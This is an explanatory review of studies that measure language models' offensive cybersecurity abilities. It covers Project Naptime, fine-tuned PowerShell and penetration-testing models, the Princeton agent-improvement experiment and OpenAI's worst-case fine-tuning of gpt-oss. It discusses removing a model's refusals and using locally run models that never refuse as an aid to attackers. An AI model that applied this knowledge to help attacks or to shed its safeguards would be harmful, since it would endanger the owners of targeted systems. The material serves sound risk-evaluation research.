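On buffer overflows, the test set-up explains nearly all of the difference in GPT-4 Turbo's scores. With a single attempt, the model scored 0.02 using Meta's prompt and 0.71 when it could reason and use tools. Allowing twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score only to 0.20, and every success was a partial solution worth half marks. Meta's original score of 0.05 measured what GPT-4 Turbo could do in one reply without reasoning or tools, and was a very poor guide to what it could do with them.

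On the harder tests, Glazunov and Brand's headline result is an improvement from 0.24 to 0.76, but their results table gives GPT-4 Turbo's original score as 0.16. Better crash detection alone doubled that to 0.32, with the same prompt and one attempt. They also found that some of the programs had an unintended and much easier solution, and when they removed it, Naptime's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The fairest comparison uses the corrected tests, the better crash detection and 20 attempts on both sides. In that comparison, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.55, which is a real gain but far smaller than the nearly fivefold one suggested by comparing 0.16 with 0.76.

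Naptime did not help every model. On the corrected tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 0.27 to 0.22 with a single attempt and improved only with repeated attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on buffer overflows, from 0.19 to 0.21 with 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand suspect that smaller models struggle to combine so many tools, which would fit GPT-3.5's small gain from PentestGPT.

But some of these low scores may be due to the set-up. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit, and at first Naptime's didn't either. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence about the flaw, the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit too. Longer attempts also helped, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory tests rising from 0.60 to 0.76 when it could take 32 steps. The UK AI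 Security Institute later measured the same effect with larger token budgets.

If a score rises while the model and the tasks stay the same, the model's abilities haven't changed, so the earlier score was only a lower limit on them, set by the test. Clark (2024) drew a similar lesson at the time in the AI newsletter *Import AI 378*, calling the language models of the day "unoptimized". Some models gained little from Naptime, however, so a low score doesn't always understate a model's abilities. Readers also have to check that the tasks and the scoring stayed the same, because on the harder tests they initially did not.

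Meta's next test suite, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024), acknowledged that Naptime's tools improved results, but still tested exploitation without tools and left the better set-up for future work. It reported that Meta's Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%. This is weak evidence about which model was the more capable attacker, because better tools had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on part of the earlier suite from almost nothing to perfect.

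Wan and colleagues also let Llama 3 models attack a Windows server on their own, and every attempt to execute an exploit failed across 85 runs. They warn that more work on prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework might improve the results. Naptime makes that warning credible, but only repeating the experiment with a better set-up would show whether it is true of Llama 3.

### How the claims have fared

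GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on the buffer overflow tests in 2024, so those tests can't measure any progress by later models. Glazunov and Brand had cautioned that even good results on such exercises are far from real security research, where nobody guarantees that there is a flaw to find. *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, reports that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, soon found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, early enough for it to be fixed before release. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt.

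*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents, then tested the best three on 80 known real-world web vulnerabilities, many more than the 15 that Fang and colleagues used. Two of the three, OpenHands and SWE-agent, were built for ordinary software engineering, so a good set-up for this work need not be specific to security. The study still describes significant challenges in turning vulnerability reports into working exploits.

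The newest evidence on known vulnerabilities is much stronger. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview autonomously built 8 working exploits across 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. That 44% rate is hardly comparable with GPT-4's 87%, because Anthropic's exploits had to run an attacker's code in a modern browser, while many of the 2024 cases were simple website flaws. Anthropic also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The Firefox result is a developer's account of its own model, but if it holds up, Rohlf's doubts about exploit development no longer apply to the best models, even if he was right about GPT-4.

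Finding unknown flaws remained difficult for longer. *ZeroDayBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities, and reported that they could not yet do so autonomously. Because the task required both steps, the result doesn't show that finding the flaws was the obstacle. The flaws GPT-6 Astra has discovered in operating systems suggest that newer models have since surpassed all three.

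## Small models fine-tuned for attack code and penetration testing

Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores without changing the model. Other researchers fine-tune small open-weight models on examples of attack code or penetration tests, and report that these models beat much larger general ones. If they are right, an attacker with modest hardware could have a capable assistant that rarely refuses and that no company monitors. But the strength of these claims depends heavily on which models the researchers compared and what they measured.

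### PowerShell commands from English descriptions

PowerShell is a scripting language that administrators use to manage computers. Attackers like to use it once they have entered a network because it comes installed with Windows. In *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) trained three code models to turn English descriptions into offensive PowerShell commands.

The dataset paired 1,127 commands from public attack-simulation frameworks and security wikis with descriptions. The models were trained on 80% of the pairs, and 10%, or about 113, were kept for the final test. The three models, CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen, are tiny by current standards. The CodeT5+ version used has 220 million parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as Llama 3 405B. Some versions were first trained on 89,814 samples of ordinary PowerShell code, but this made no consistent difference once the fine-tuning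 was long enough.

The team scored each generated command in several ways. Edit similarity counts the single-character changes needed to turn the command into the reference command from the dataset, rescaled so that 100% means identical. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences the two have in common. A syntax checker tested whether PowerShell could read the command at all. Finally, the team ran both commands on a virtual Windows machine and compared the system events they caused. If P is the share of the generated command's events that the reference also caused, and R is the share of the reference's events that the generated command reproduced, then the execution score is

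F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | Edit similarity before fine-tuning | Edit similarity after | BLEU-4 | Valid syntax | Execution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 7.0% | 50.2% | 18.5% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| CodeGPT | 12.3% | 50.2% | 21.7% | 98.2% | 88.4% |
| CodeGen | 0.4% | 48.7% | 18.5% | 98.2% | 88.2% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 33.8% | not fine-tuned | 7.5% | 95.6% | 82.9% |

(The last three columns show the fine-tuned versions of the small models.)

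With the same tasks and base models, fine-tuning raised edit similarity by 38 to 48 percentage points, but from a very low starting point. Without PowerShell training, the models mostly answered in Python, so much of what they learned was to write in PowerShell.

The comparison with ChatGPT 3.5 is less convincing. ChatGPT received an instruction and one example, while the small models had trained on about 900 pairs from the same collection as the test. CodeGPT's BLEU-4 score was nearly three times ChatGPT's, but when the team ran the commands, CodeGPT led by less than six points. ChatGPT wrote more syntactically valid commands than CodeT5+ and only about three fewer than the other two small models.

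In *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026), Bessa, Claro and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. Their system, RedShell, uses fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They doubled the earlier dataset of 1,127 commands by adding 1,135 more, but trained most of the models they compared on the original set. Fine-tuning on that original set took 28 to 47 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

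At least 90% of RedShell's commands had valid syntax, and average edit similarity was above 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder did best, and Bessa and colleagues report that it beat the three older fine-tuned models on every similarity measure. It also beat two general models, ChatGPT 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. However, they took ChatGPT's scores from the 2024 study, which calculated BLEU-4 with different software, so that part of the comparison may be slightly inaccurate.

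### Why a similar command may not help an attacker

A syntax score above 90% shows that a model has learned to write PowerShell, but not that its commands do what the user wanted. A command that prints today's date would pass the syntax check, whatever the user had asked for. In the 2024 test, two of the fine-tuned models had fewer syntax errors than the reference commands, some of which contained unfilled placeholders.

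Edit similarity has a different weakness because it compares a command's text rather than its effect. A 40-character command with one wrong digit in a network address scores 97.5% but targets the wrong machine. A command that spells out an option the reference abbreviates loses points even though it does the same thing. The measure therefore favours a model that has learned the dataset's conventions, which ChatGPT had no opportunity to do.

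The small models may also have memorized parts of the dataset. Liguori and colleagues print four examples of model output. In one, which they present as a success, the English description names one program, but the reference command starts a different one, a tool for viewing stored passwords. The fine-tuned model's command also used that tool, although nothing in the description pointed to it. The training data most likely contained an almost identical command, since a random split can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

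Running the commands is a better test, but the execution scores probably overstate every model's ability. PowerShell loads standard Windows libraries whenever it starts, and the recorded events include this loading, so even a useless command would match some of the reference's events. The team had also switched off the machine's main defences and installed the attack tools beforehand.

Bessa and colleagues accept that syntax and similarity cannot show whether a command works, so they added a functional test. They planned a ten-stage simulated attack against a machine with known weaknesses, and asked RedShell's best model and ChatGPT for the command at each stage. Both were highly effective. RedShell also scored 100% on "correctness", which measures how well a command follows good penetration-testing practice, and ChatGPT scored lower. A command could fail on correctness and still work, so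 it is unclear how much RedShell's higher score would help an attacker. The test was also very small, and even a perfect score on ten independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of 74%.

The researchers supplied the plan, and their requests named specific tools and targets. A person who can write such requests already knows most of what the attack requires. Neither PowerShell study had human participants, so neither measured uplift. A fair control group would have had a search engine and might have done well, since the original commands came largely from public websites and toolkits.

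The strongest argument that RedShell provides uplift is about access more than skill. ChatGPT refused some requests, while RedShell ran on a local machine and produced its commands without refusals. A small model of equal skill could make a real difference to a user who can't get past a commercial model's refusals. The test did not measure how much those refusals would slow an attacker or lower the chance of success.

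### CIPHER's advice on the next step

A penetration tester also has to decide what to try next. In *CIPHER*, Pratama, Suryanto and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot to advise beginners on that decision. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, on general conversations and security material. The security material included write-ups of how experienced testers broke into more than 300 practice machines.

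The test of the advice used 2,124 questions drawn from write-ups of 35 newer machines. Each question listed what the tester knew at that point and asked for the most likely next action. Llama 3 70B rated how closely each answer matched the write-up in its expected outcome, the service it targeted and the type of vulnerability. In a separate test, Qwen1.5 72B graded answers to security questions against explanations written by GPT-4.

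| Model | Security questions | Next-step advice |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER, with preference training | 83.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | not tested | 51.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | 71.6 | 50.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 49.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.0 | 48.9 |
| Lily (Mistral 7B, security) | 56.9 | 35.5 |

(Scores are out of 100. The last column averages the results for four levels of machine difficulty.)

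CIPHER scored less than one point higher than Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size. Llama also graded the answers, and Pratama and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own. But the test favoured CIPHER in another way, because its write-ups came from the same blog as those in CIPHER's training data. The machines were new to CIPHER, but it had been trained to predict that author's choices. The sizes of these opposing biases are unknown, so the two models are best treated as tied.

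OpenHermes 2.5 is a more useful comparison than Llama because it is also a Mistral 7B model, trained on the same collection of general conversations as CIPHER but not on its security material. CIPHER beat it by about 12 points on the security questions and by only 2 points on next-step advice. Security training seems to have improved the model's explanations much more than its decisions about what to do next.

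Even this comparison is imperfect, because CIPHER had an additional round of training on human preferences and the two models may start from different versions of Mistral 7B. The paper's text gives CIPHER's base as version 0.3, a diagram gives 0.1, and the name of one CIPHER model refers to 0.2. Mistral 7B Instruct also beat OpenHermes by 7 points on the security questions without any special security training, so differences unrelated to security can change the scores too.

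Specialised training can make a model worse. Lily, a version of Mistral fine-tuned for cybersecurity, scored 13 points below Mistral 7B Instruct on next-step advice. Training on security data is therefore no evidence that a model is better at attacking than the model it came from.

The advice scores also measure agreement with one tester's choices. In one question, a program would not run because of a version conflict, and the tester who wrote the write-up solved this by running it in an isolated container. CIPHER suggested the same. Qwen1.5 72B suggested installing the required version, which the researchers counted as incorrect, although a human might well have tried it. After every answer, right or wrong, the next question continued from what the tester had found, so a bad suggestion never led the model into a dead end, though it could during an actual test.

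### xOffense and the models behind its baselines

Unlike CIPHER, *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) carries out the penetration test itself. It uses Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked examples of penetration testing. Several agents built on the model handle reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and a coordinator revises the plan when a step fails.

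The xOffense paper reports that the system completed 79.17% of sub-tasks and 72.72% of whole tasks. The second figure matches 24 of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench, one of the paper's two benchmarks. VulnBot, the earlier system on which xOffense is based, had completed 69.05% of sub-tasks and 30.3% of whole tasks on that benchmark, which matches 10 of 33.

xOffense beat VulnBot by only 10 percentage points on sub-tasks but by 42 on whole tasks. If the tasks were equally long and both figures came from the same attempts, VulnBot completed about 56% of the sub-tasks in the tasks it failed. xOffense was much better at finishing tasks, which matters because an attacker usually gains little from a break-in that stops halfway. The 95% interval for the whole-task difference runs from about 21 to 64 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 33 tasks.

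The cause is much less clear, because the baselines listed in the paper's conclusion don't include Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning. They are GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, PentestGPT and VulnBot running on Llama 3 405B. Llama 3 405B is far larger than Qwen3-32B, but it came out in July 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. Developers improved small models quickly in that period, so a 2025 model can beat a larger one from 2024 without any security training. PentestGPT adds uncertainty because its results depended heavily on the model it ran on.

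Phung and colleagues also changed the test set-up. Their agents receive "grey-box" prompts, which give partial information about the target, such as hints about its protocols, the services observed and summaries of earlier scans. A memory system condenses long output from security tools to fit the model's limited context window. In PentestGPT, GPT-4 did noticeably worse without a similar module, so adding one can improve results substantially without any fine-tuning.

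xOffense as a whole may well outperform earlier systems, which is what matters to someone choosing software. The paper also argues that a mid-sized model adapted to penetration testing can replace a much larger one, but the comparison with VulnBot doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the improvement. Showing that would require running xOffense on the original Qwen3-32B with the same prompts, memory system and number of attempts. Running VulnBot on the original Qwen3-32B as well would show how much of the improvement came from the newer model alone. Both tests are feasible because Qwen3's parameters are public and xOffense kept VulnBot's three-phase structure.

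### Separating fine-tuning from a better base model

As with models and tools, a study can separate the two causes by testing every combination: an older and a newer base model, each before and after the same fine-tuning, with everything else unchanged. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
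| Newer | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Effect of the newer model | 35 points | 15 points | |

Fine-tuning added 25 points to the older model's score but only 5 to the newer one's, because the newer model's earlier training had already covered most of the same material. The older model's gain therefore doesn't show how much the newer one would improve. A researcher who compared only the fine-tuned newer model with the original older one would find a gain of 40 points and might wrongly credit all of it to fine-tuning.

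A newer model might instead learn more from the same data, for instance because it can combine new knowledge with better planning. In that case, fine-tuning results from an old model would understate the risk from a new one. The difference between the two fine-tuning effects, here 5 − 25 = −20 points, shows whether the newer model gains more or less than the older one.

Estimating that difference takes a lot of data because it combines the uncertainty in four success rates. With 100 separate tasks for each rate, the 95% interval around −20 extends about 18 points in either direction. With 33 tasks, as in AutoPenBench, it extends about 32 points, too wide to tell whether the difference is positive or negative. Running all four versions on the same tasks and repeating each task several times would narrow the interval.

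The PowerShell studies come close to this design by accident, since both trained models on the same 1,127 commands. Their results for edit similarity fill three of the four cells:

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, CodeGPT and CodeGen | 0.4% to 12% | 49% to 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | not reported | above 50% |

Bessa and colleagues do not compare their fine-tuned models with the original models, so their study doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 33.8% without any fine-tuning, gives a rough baseline. If the original Qwen2.5-Coder did about as well, RedShell's training might have added less than half of what the older models gained. It could also have added more, since "above 50%" sets no upper limit.

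The results after fine-tuning are also surprisingly close, with the same round figure of 50% reported for CodeT5+ and for a base model with over 30 times as many parameters. Perhaps similarity to a single reference stops rising once a model writes good PowerShell in its own way, which would be another reason to test whether the commands work.

The four-way design would be more informative if it also included a copy of each model trained on the same amount of material unrelated to security. This would separate out any gain from learning the answer format. OpenHermes is roughly this kind of control for CIPHER, and comparing the two reduces the apparent benefit of security training to about 2 points. For the PowerShell task, even putting a few dozen example pairs in the original model's prompt would help show how much of the gain is style.

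All four projects trained their models mainly to imitate written examples. A small gain from that method doesn't rule out a larger gain from another method, such as the reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges that OpenAI used with gpt-oss.

### Specialised models against current general ones

An attacker choosing a model cares more about whether a specialised model beats the best general-purpose one than about how much fine-tuning improved it. *CAIBench*, a set of security benchmarks that the company Alias Robotics published in October 2025, compares the two kinds directly. On its cyber ranges, the company's specialised model alias1 scored 50%, the same as Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the company's alias0 scored 30%. Alias Robotics built the benchmark and has a commercial interest in alias1, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

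Taken at face value, the tie means that specialisation brought alias1 level with a strong general model of its time, but not ahead of it. Crediting alias1's 20-point lead over alias0 to security training would require scores for the models underlying both products in the same test set-up.

The other specialised models were compared with weaker models. RedShell appeared in 2026, but the general models it was tested against were DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and ChatGPT 3.5, which was already the free version when Liguori and colleagues tested it for their 2024 paper. An April 2026 revision of *xOffense* still lists GPT-4o and Llama 3 models among its baselines. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced Claude Mythos Preview. Beating GPT-4o or ChatGPT 3.5 is no evidence that a small fine-tuned model can compete with those systems. An attacker in 2026 would more likely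 choose one because it runs privately and doesn't refuse.

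## The Princeton experiment: improving an open model on eight GPU-hours

RedShell and CIPHER learned from human-written examples. An attacker may have no such examples, only a published model and some rented hardware. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such an attacker could improve a hacking agent.

The team, mostly from Princeton University, built the agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The budget was the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a total rental cost of less than $36. Using a fixed budget matched policy proposals such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have applied the rules for a model to copies fine-tuned within a set amount of computing.

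The agent got no help from solution write-ups, stronger models or human corrections. Wei and colleagues excluded such help because it would make it unclear whether the risk came from the model or from the outside source. Real attackers can use all three, so the test was conservative in this respect. But the researchers wrote the software that ran the improvements, and the $36 cost doesn't include their labour.

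### Five improvements and three sets of exercises

Wei and colleagues tried five ways to improve the agent. The agent could make more attempts at a task, or take more rounds within an attempt, where a round is one action and the response to it. After a failure, the model could revise its own instructions for the next attempt. It could also redesign the agent's workflow, the order in which the agent plans, reasons and uses tools. The team also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts.

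Most of the tests used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten exercises that no agent could solve, for example because a server no longer existed. They split the other 90 into 54 for development, where the agent could practise, and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in both groups.

They also used the 200 university-level exercises of NYU CTF and the 40 professional-level ones of Cybench. The Cybench exercises come from four competitions and cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous problems. *Cybench* (2024) chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training, and used the time of the first human solution to get a range of difficulties.

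By default, the agent had 12 runs at each exercise and up to 20 rounds per run.

### How pass@k works

The researchers scored the agent by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

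Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 9/12 = 25%. For four attempts, there are 495 ways to choose four runs out of 12, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%.

The simpler calculation 1 − 0.75^4 gives 68%. This method gives results that are too low on average because it treats 25%, an estimate from 12 runs, as the true success rate. The formula corrects that bias, but its results for single tasks are still rough. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@10 is 100%, because any ten of those runs must include a success. With no successes, pass@k is zero for every k, although the true success rate could be as high as 22%.

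How much an agent gains from extra attempts depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per task, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores almost 100%.

### Where the 40% gain came from

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks on a single attempt. Wei and colleagues report that eight GPU-hours raised this by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which means a score of at least 81% and a gain of at least 23 percentage points. Revising the instructions after each failure gained the most. The paper shows most scores only in graphs, but its counts of failed tasks make it possible to calculate several of them:

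| Change to the agent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, instructions revised after each failure | 55% | 81% |
| Ten attempts, nothing revised | 58% | 81% |
| New workflow, one attempt | 55% | 63% |
| 30 rounds instead of 20, one attempt | 55% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successes, one attempt | 55% | 53% |

(All scores are for the 36 InterCode test tasks. The "before" column always describes the unmodified agent on one attempt, and its two values appear to come from different sets of runs.)

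Ten plain attempts produce a relative gain of 39%, which is nearly all of the headline gain, without any change to the agent. After ten attempts, revising the instructions was ahead of plain repetition by less than a third of a task. Its lead was larger after five attempts, but still less than one task out of 36. Eight GPU-hours are enough for up to 33 plain attempts or 15 with revisions, more than the table shows.

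The headline result mostly compares one attempt with many, so "improving the agent" is a slightly misleading description of it. Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude from it that evaluators should keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. With the new workflow, the agent solved about three more tasks on a single attempt, which is better evidence that modification itself helps.

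The paper's evidence on fine-tuning is contradictory. The team trained the model on 33 successful attempts from the development tasks. A graph shows the model doing better on the test tasks after five passes through these attempts, and according to the text, it consistently beat the original. But the table of failures lists an average of 16.8 failed tasks after this training, compared with 16.2 before. After ten passes, the agent also got stuck repeating itself twice as often. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that training a model on a few dozen of its own successes makes it better at attacking.

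The paper shows its 95% confidence intervals only as shaded bands, without numbers. They cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. If the 36 test tasks were a random sample of similar exercises, a score of 29 out of 36 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 65% and 90%.

### When an attacker can start again

Repeated attempts help most when a failure doesn't affect later attempts. An attacker who has copied a program or an encrypted file can work on it indefinitely, starting each attempt from the same state. Wei and colleagues call such environments "non-stateful". In a "stateful" environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, or a defender may notice the attack and block its source.

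Suppose each attempt has a 25% chance of success and a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of success within four attempts is 33%, and further attempts would add almost nothing. If there were no alarm, the chance within four attempts would be 68%.

For environments that an attacker cannot reset, Wei and colleagues therefore count only the first attempt. The new workflow has the best single-attempt score in the table above, 63%, a relative gain of about 15%. The headline figure of more than 40% applies only where the attacker can start again.

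A target that can't be reset is less protected than it may seem. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can study the target, build a copy and practise on that before making the one attempt that counts. An attacker who doesn't care which company to break into can also get repeated attempts by trying each of many similar targets once.

### InterCode CTF was nearly solved already

Five months before the Princeton paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that simple agents could solve 81 of 85 InterCode tasks, or 95%. Earlier studies had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. The team, from Palisade Research, used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview for planning, with five attempts per task.

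The 40% and 72% were out of all 100 tasks, but Palisade left out 15, mostly because they needed internet resources that were unavailable. Counting those 15 as failures would reduce Palisade's score to 81%.

A comparison within Palisade's own tests is more informative. With the original agent design, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in ten attempts. With the new design, it solved 79 in five attempts, even when it also did the planning. The biggest improvement came from having the model write down its reasoning before each action. Changes to the test set-up had a similar effect in Project Naptime.

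Some of the success may have come from memorization. InterCode's exercises are public, and one of Palisade's agents sometimes answered with the hidden string from a different task. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine tasks right, although seven of these may have been easy. Leaving out all nine would barely change the result, since the best agent solved at least 72 of the other 76. But this check would not detect a model that had memorized how to solve a task but not its answer. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that the training data contained part of the benchmark, but believe most of the improvement was genuine.

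### Does the result carry over to other models and tasks?

A model that already solves nearly everything cannot match the size of the Princeton gain. The largest possible relative gain is 72% from a baseline of 58%, but about 5% from Palisade's 95%. A 40% relative gain on a baseline of 80% would put the score above 100%.

Even the baseline depends on the set-up. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 68% on InterCode for the same unmodified Qwen2.5 model. That test used a different agent, allowed 40 rounds and covered 91 tasks, so the two baselines are not strictly comparable. But the ten-point difference between them equals a large part of the gain Wei and colleagues reported.

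The Princeton agent mostly failed on harder exercises, solving about 3% of NYU CTF and 6.5% of Cybench per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds changed each score by about one point. Wei and colleagues report that more attempts helped on these exercises too, but they ran the comparison under a fixed budget only on InterCode, so there is no equivalent of the 40% figure for university-level or professional-level tasks.

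No published study seems to have repeated the experiment exactly on newer models. The closest is *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four newer models: Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. It used NYU CTF, the penetration tests in AutoPenBench, and a set of real vulnerabilities with and without descriptions. The system revises the agent's instructions, tools and stored knowledge after each failure, and keeps several competing versions.

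| Average across models and tests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 21% |
| Four attempts, nothing revised | 28% |
| 16 attempts, nothing revised | 29% |
| 16 attempts, agent revised after failures | 43% |

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, plain repetition stopped helping after about four attempts, while revision added almost 14 points. In the Princeton experiment, the two methods were nearly tied after ten attempts. One likely reason is that the tasks differed in difficulty. The Princeton agent could solve many high-school exercises with a lucky attempt, so repetition was enough. Harder tasks may require an approach that an unchanged agent never tries. Fan and colleagues also revised much more of the agent than just its instructions, which could explain part of the difference.

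This is stronger evidence than the Princeton paper's that testing an unmodified agent understates what a modified one can do. It comes from newer models and harder tasks, and both sides of the comparison got 16 attempts. But every attempt started afresh, so the result has the same limitation for live targets.

Fine-tuning looks more effective with the outside help that Wei and colleagues excluded. Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful attempts by two larger models, which had received public write-ups as hints for some tasks. Its single-attempt score rose from 66% to 84% on InterCode, from 5% to 10% on NYU CTF and from 5% to 17.5% on Cybench (from about two tasks to seven). *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used 9,464 synthetic examples, nearly 20 times as many, and its version of Qwen3-32B did about as well as Zhuo and colleagues' on InterCode and Cybench and somewhat better on NYU CTF.

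Training on successful attempts could also teach an agent guesses and shortcuts that would be useless against a real target. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticizes CTF-Dojo for accepting attempts as training material if they produced the right answer, without examining how the agent got there. The same objection applies to the 33 examples in the Princeton experiment.

Gains from fine-tuning also vary between models. Wallace and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they trained gpt-oss for cyber tasks.

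Larger budgets still matter for recent models. AISI found that about 8% of its own cyber tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens per task, and some took up to 50 million. The Princeton experiment's general warning therefore still applies, though its numbers are out of date.

Anyone who repeated the experiment on a current frontier model would need different exercises, because Cybench, like InterCode before it, has become too easy for the best models. In tests described in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models, including the larger version of gpt-oss, solved only 17% to 27% of Cybench with ten attempts. But Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in a 35-task subset on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within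 reach of novices* recommends adding environments with active defenders. Such tests would also show how much repeated attempts still help when somebody responds to the failures.

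## OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss to its cyber limit

The attacker in the Princeton experiment had less than $36 to spend on computing. When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues assumed a far richer attacker, a group with skilled engineers, its own training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such a group could train an existing model much further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

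The researchers then trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. The researchers trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

### Training on 264 challenges

The team used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Further training removed nearly all of its refusals without weakening its general abilities. The team then trained it for cybersecurity on 264 public CTFs, some at high-school level, some at university level and some unrated. The CTFs covered areas including cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics and attacks on programs and websites. The model worked in a terminal with common security software and could browse the web, except for sites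 that hosted solutions.

Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level CTFs out of training and used Cybench to decide when to stop, so the professional CTFs had no influence on the model before the final test. This is a cleaner design than most fine-tuning studies of small models used. The final test also included five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The only comparison model was o3, then among OpenAI's most capable released models in cybersecurity. The team used the ordinary commercial version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. No humans took the tests, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs.

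METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Those limits probably ruled out spending a long time collecting better training material, as a patient attacker could.

### A gain too small to tell from chance

On the professional CTFs, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

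The CTF result is a fairly weak null result. Some of the paper's intervals are several percentage points wide, so a real gain of a few points could have gone undetected. The paper calls them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover only 90% and are narrower than true 95% intervals would be.

The ranges add little to this, because a model that got twice as far before stopping would still have scored 0%.

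Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways to raise the CTF score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, had it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best one, and allowed it more attempts. According to the paper, none of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

For repeated attempts, this can be true only up to some number, because the paper also estimates that 367 attempts per challenge would bring the score on professional CTFs to 75%. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the measured scores:

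pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time (an invented figure). Fourteen independent attempts would then reach 75%. For the curve to reach 75% only at 367 attempts, α would have to be about 0.44, making those 367 attempts equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

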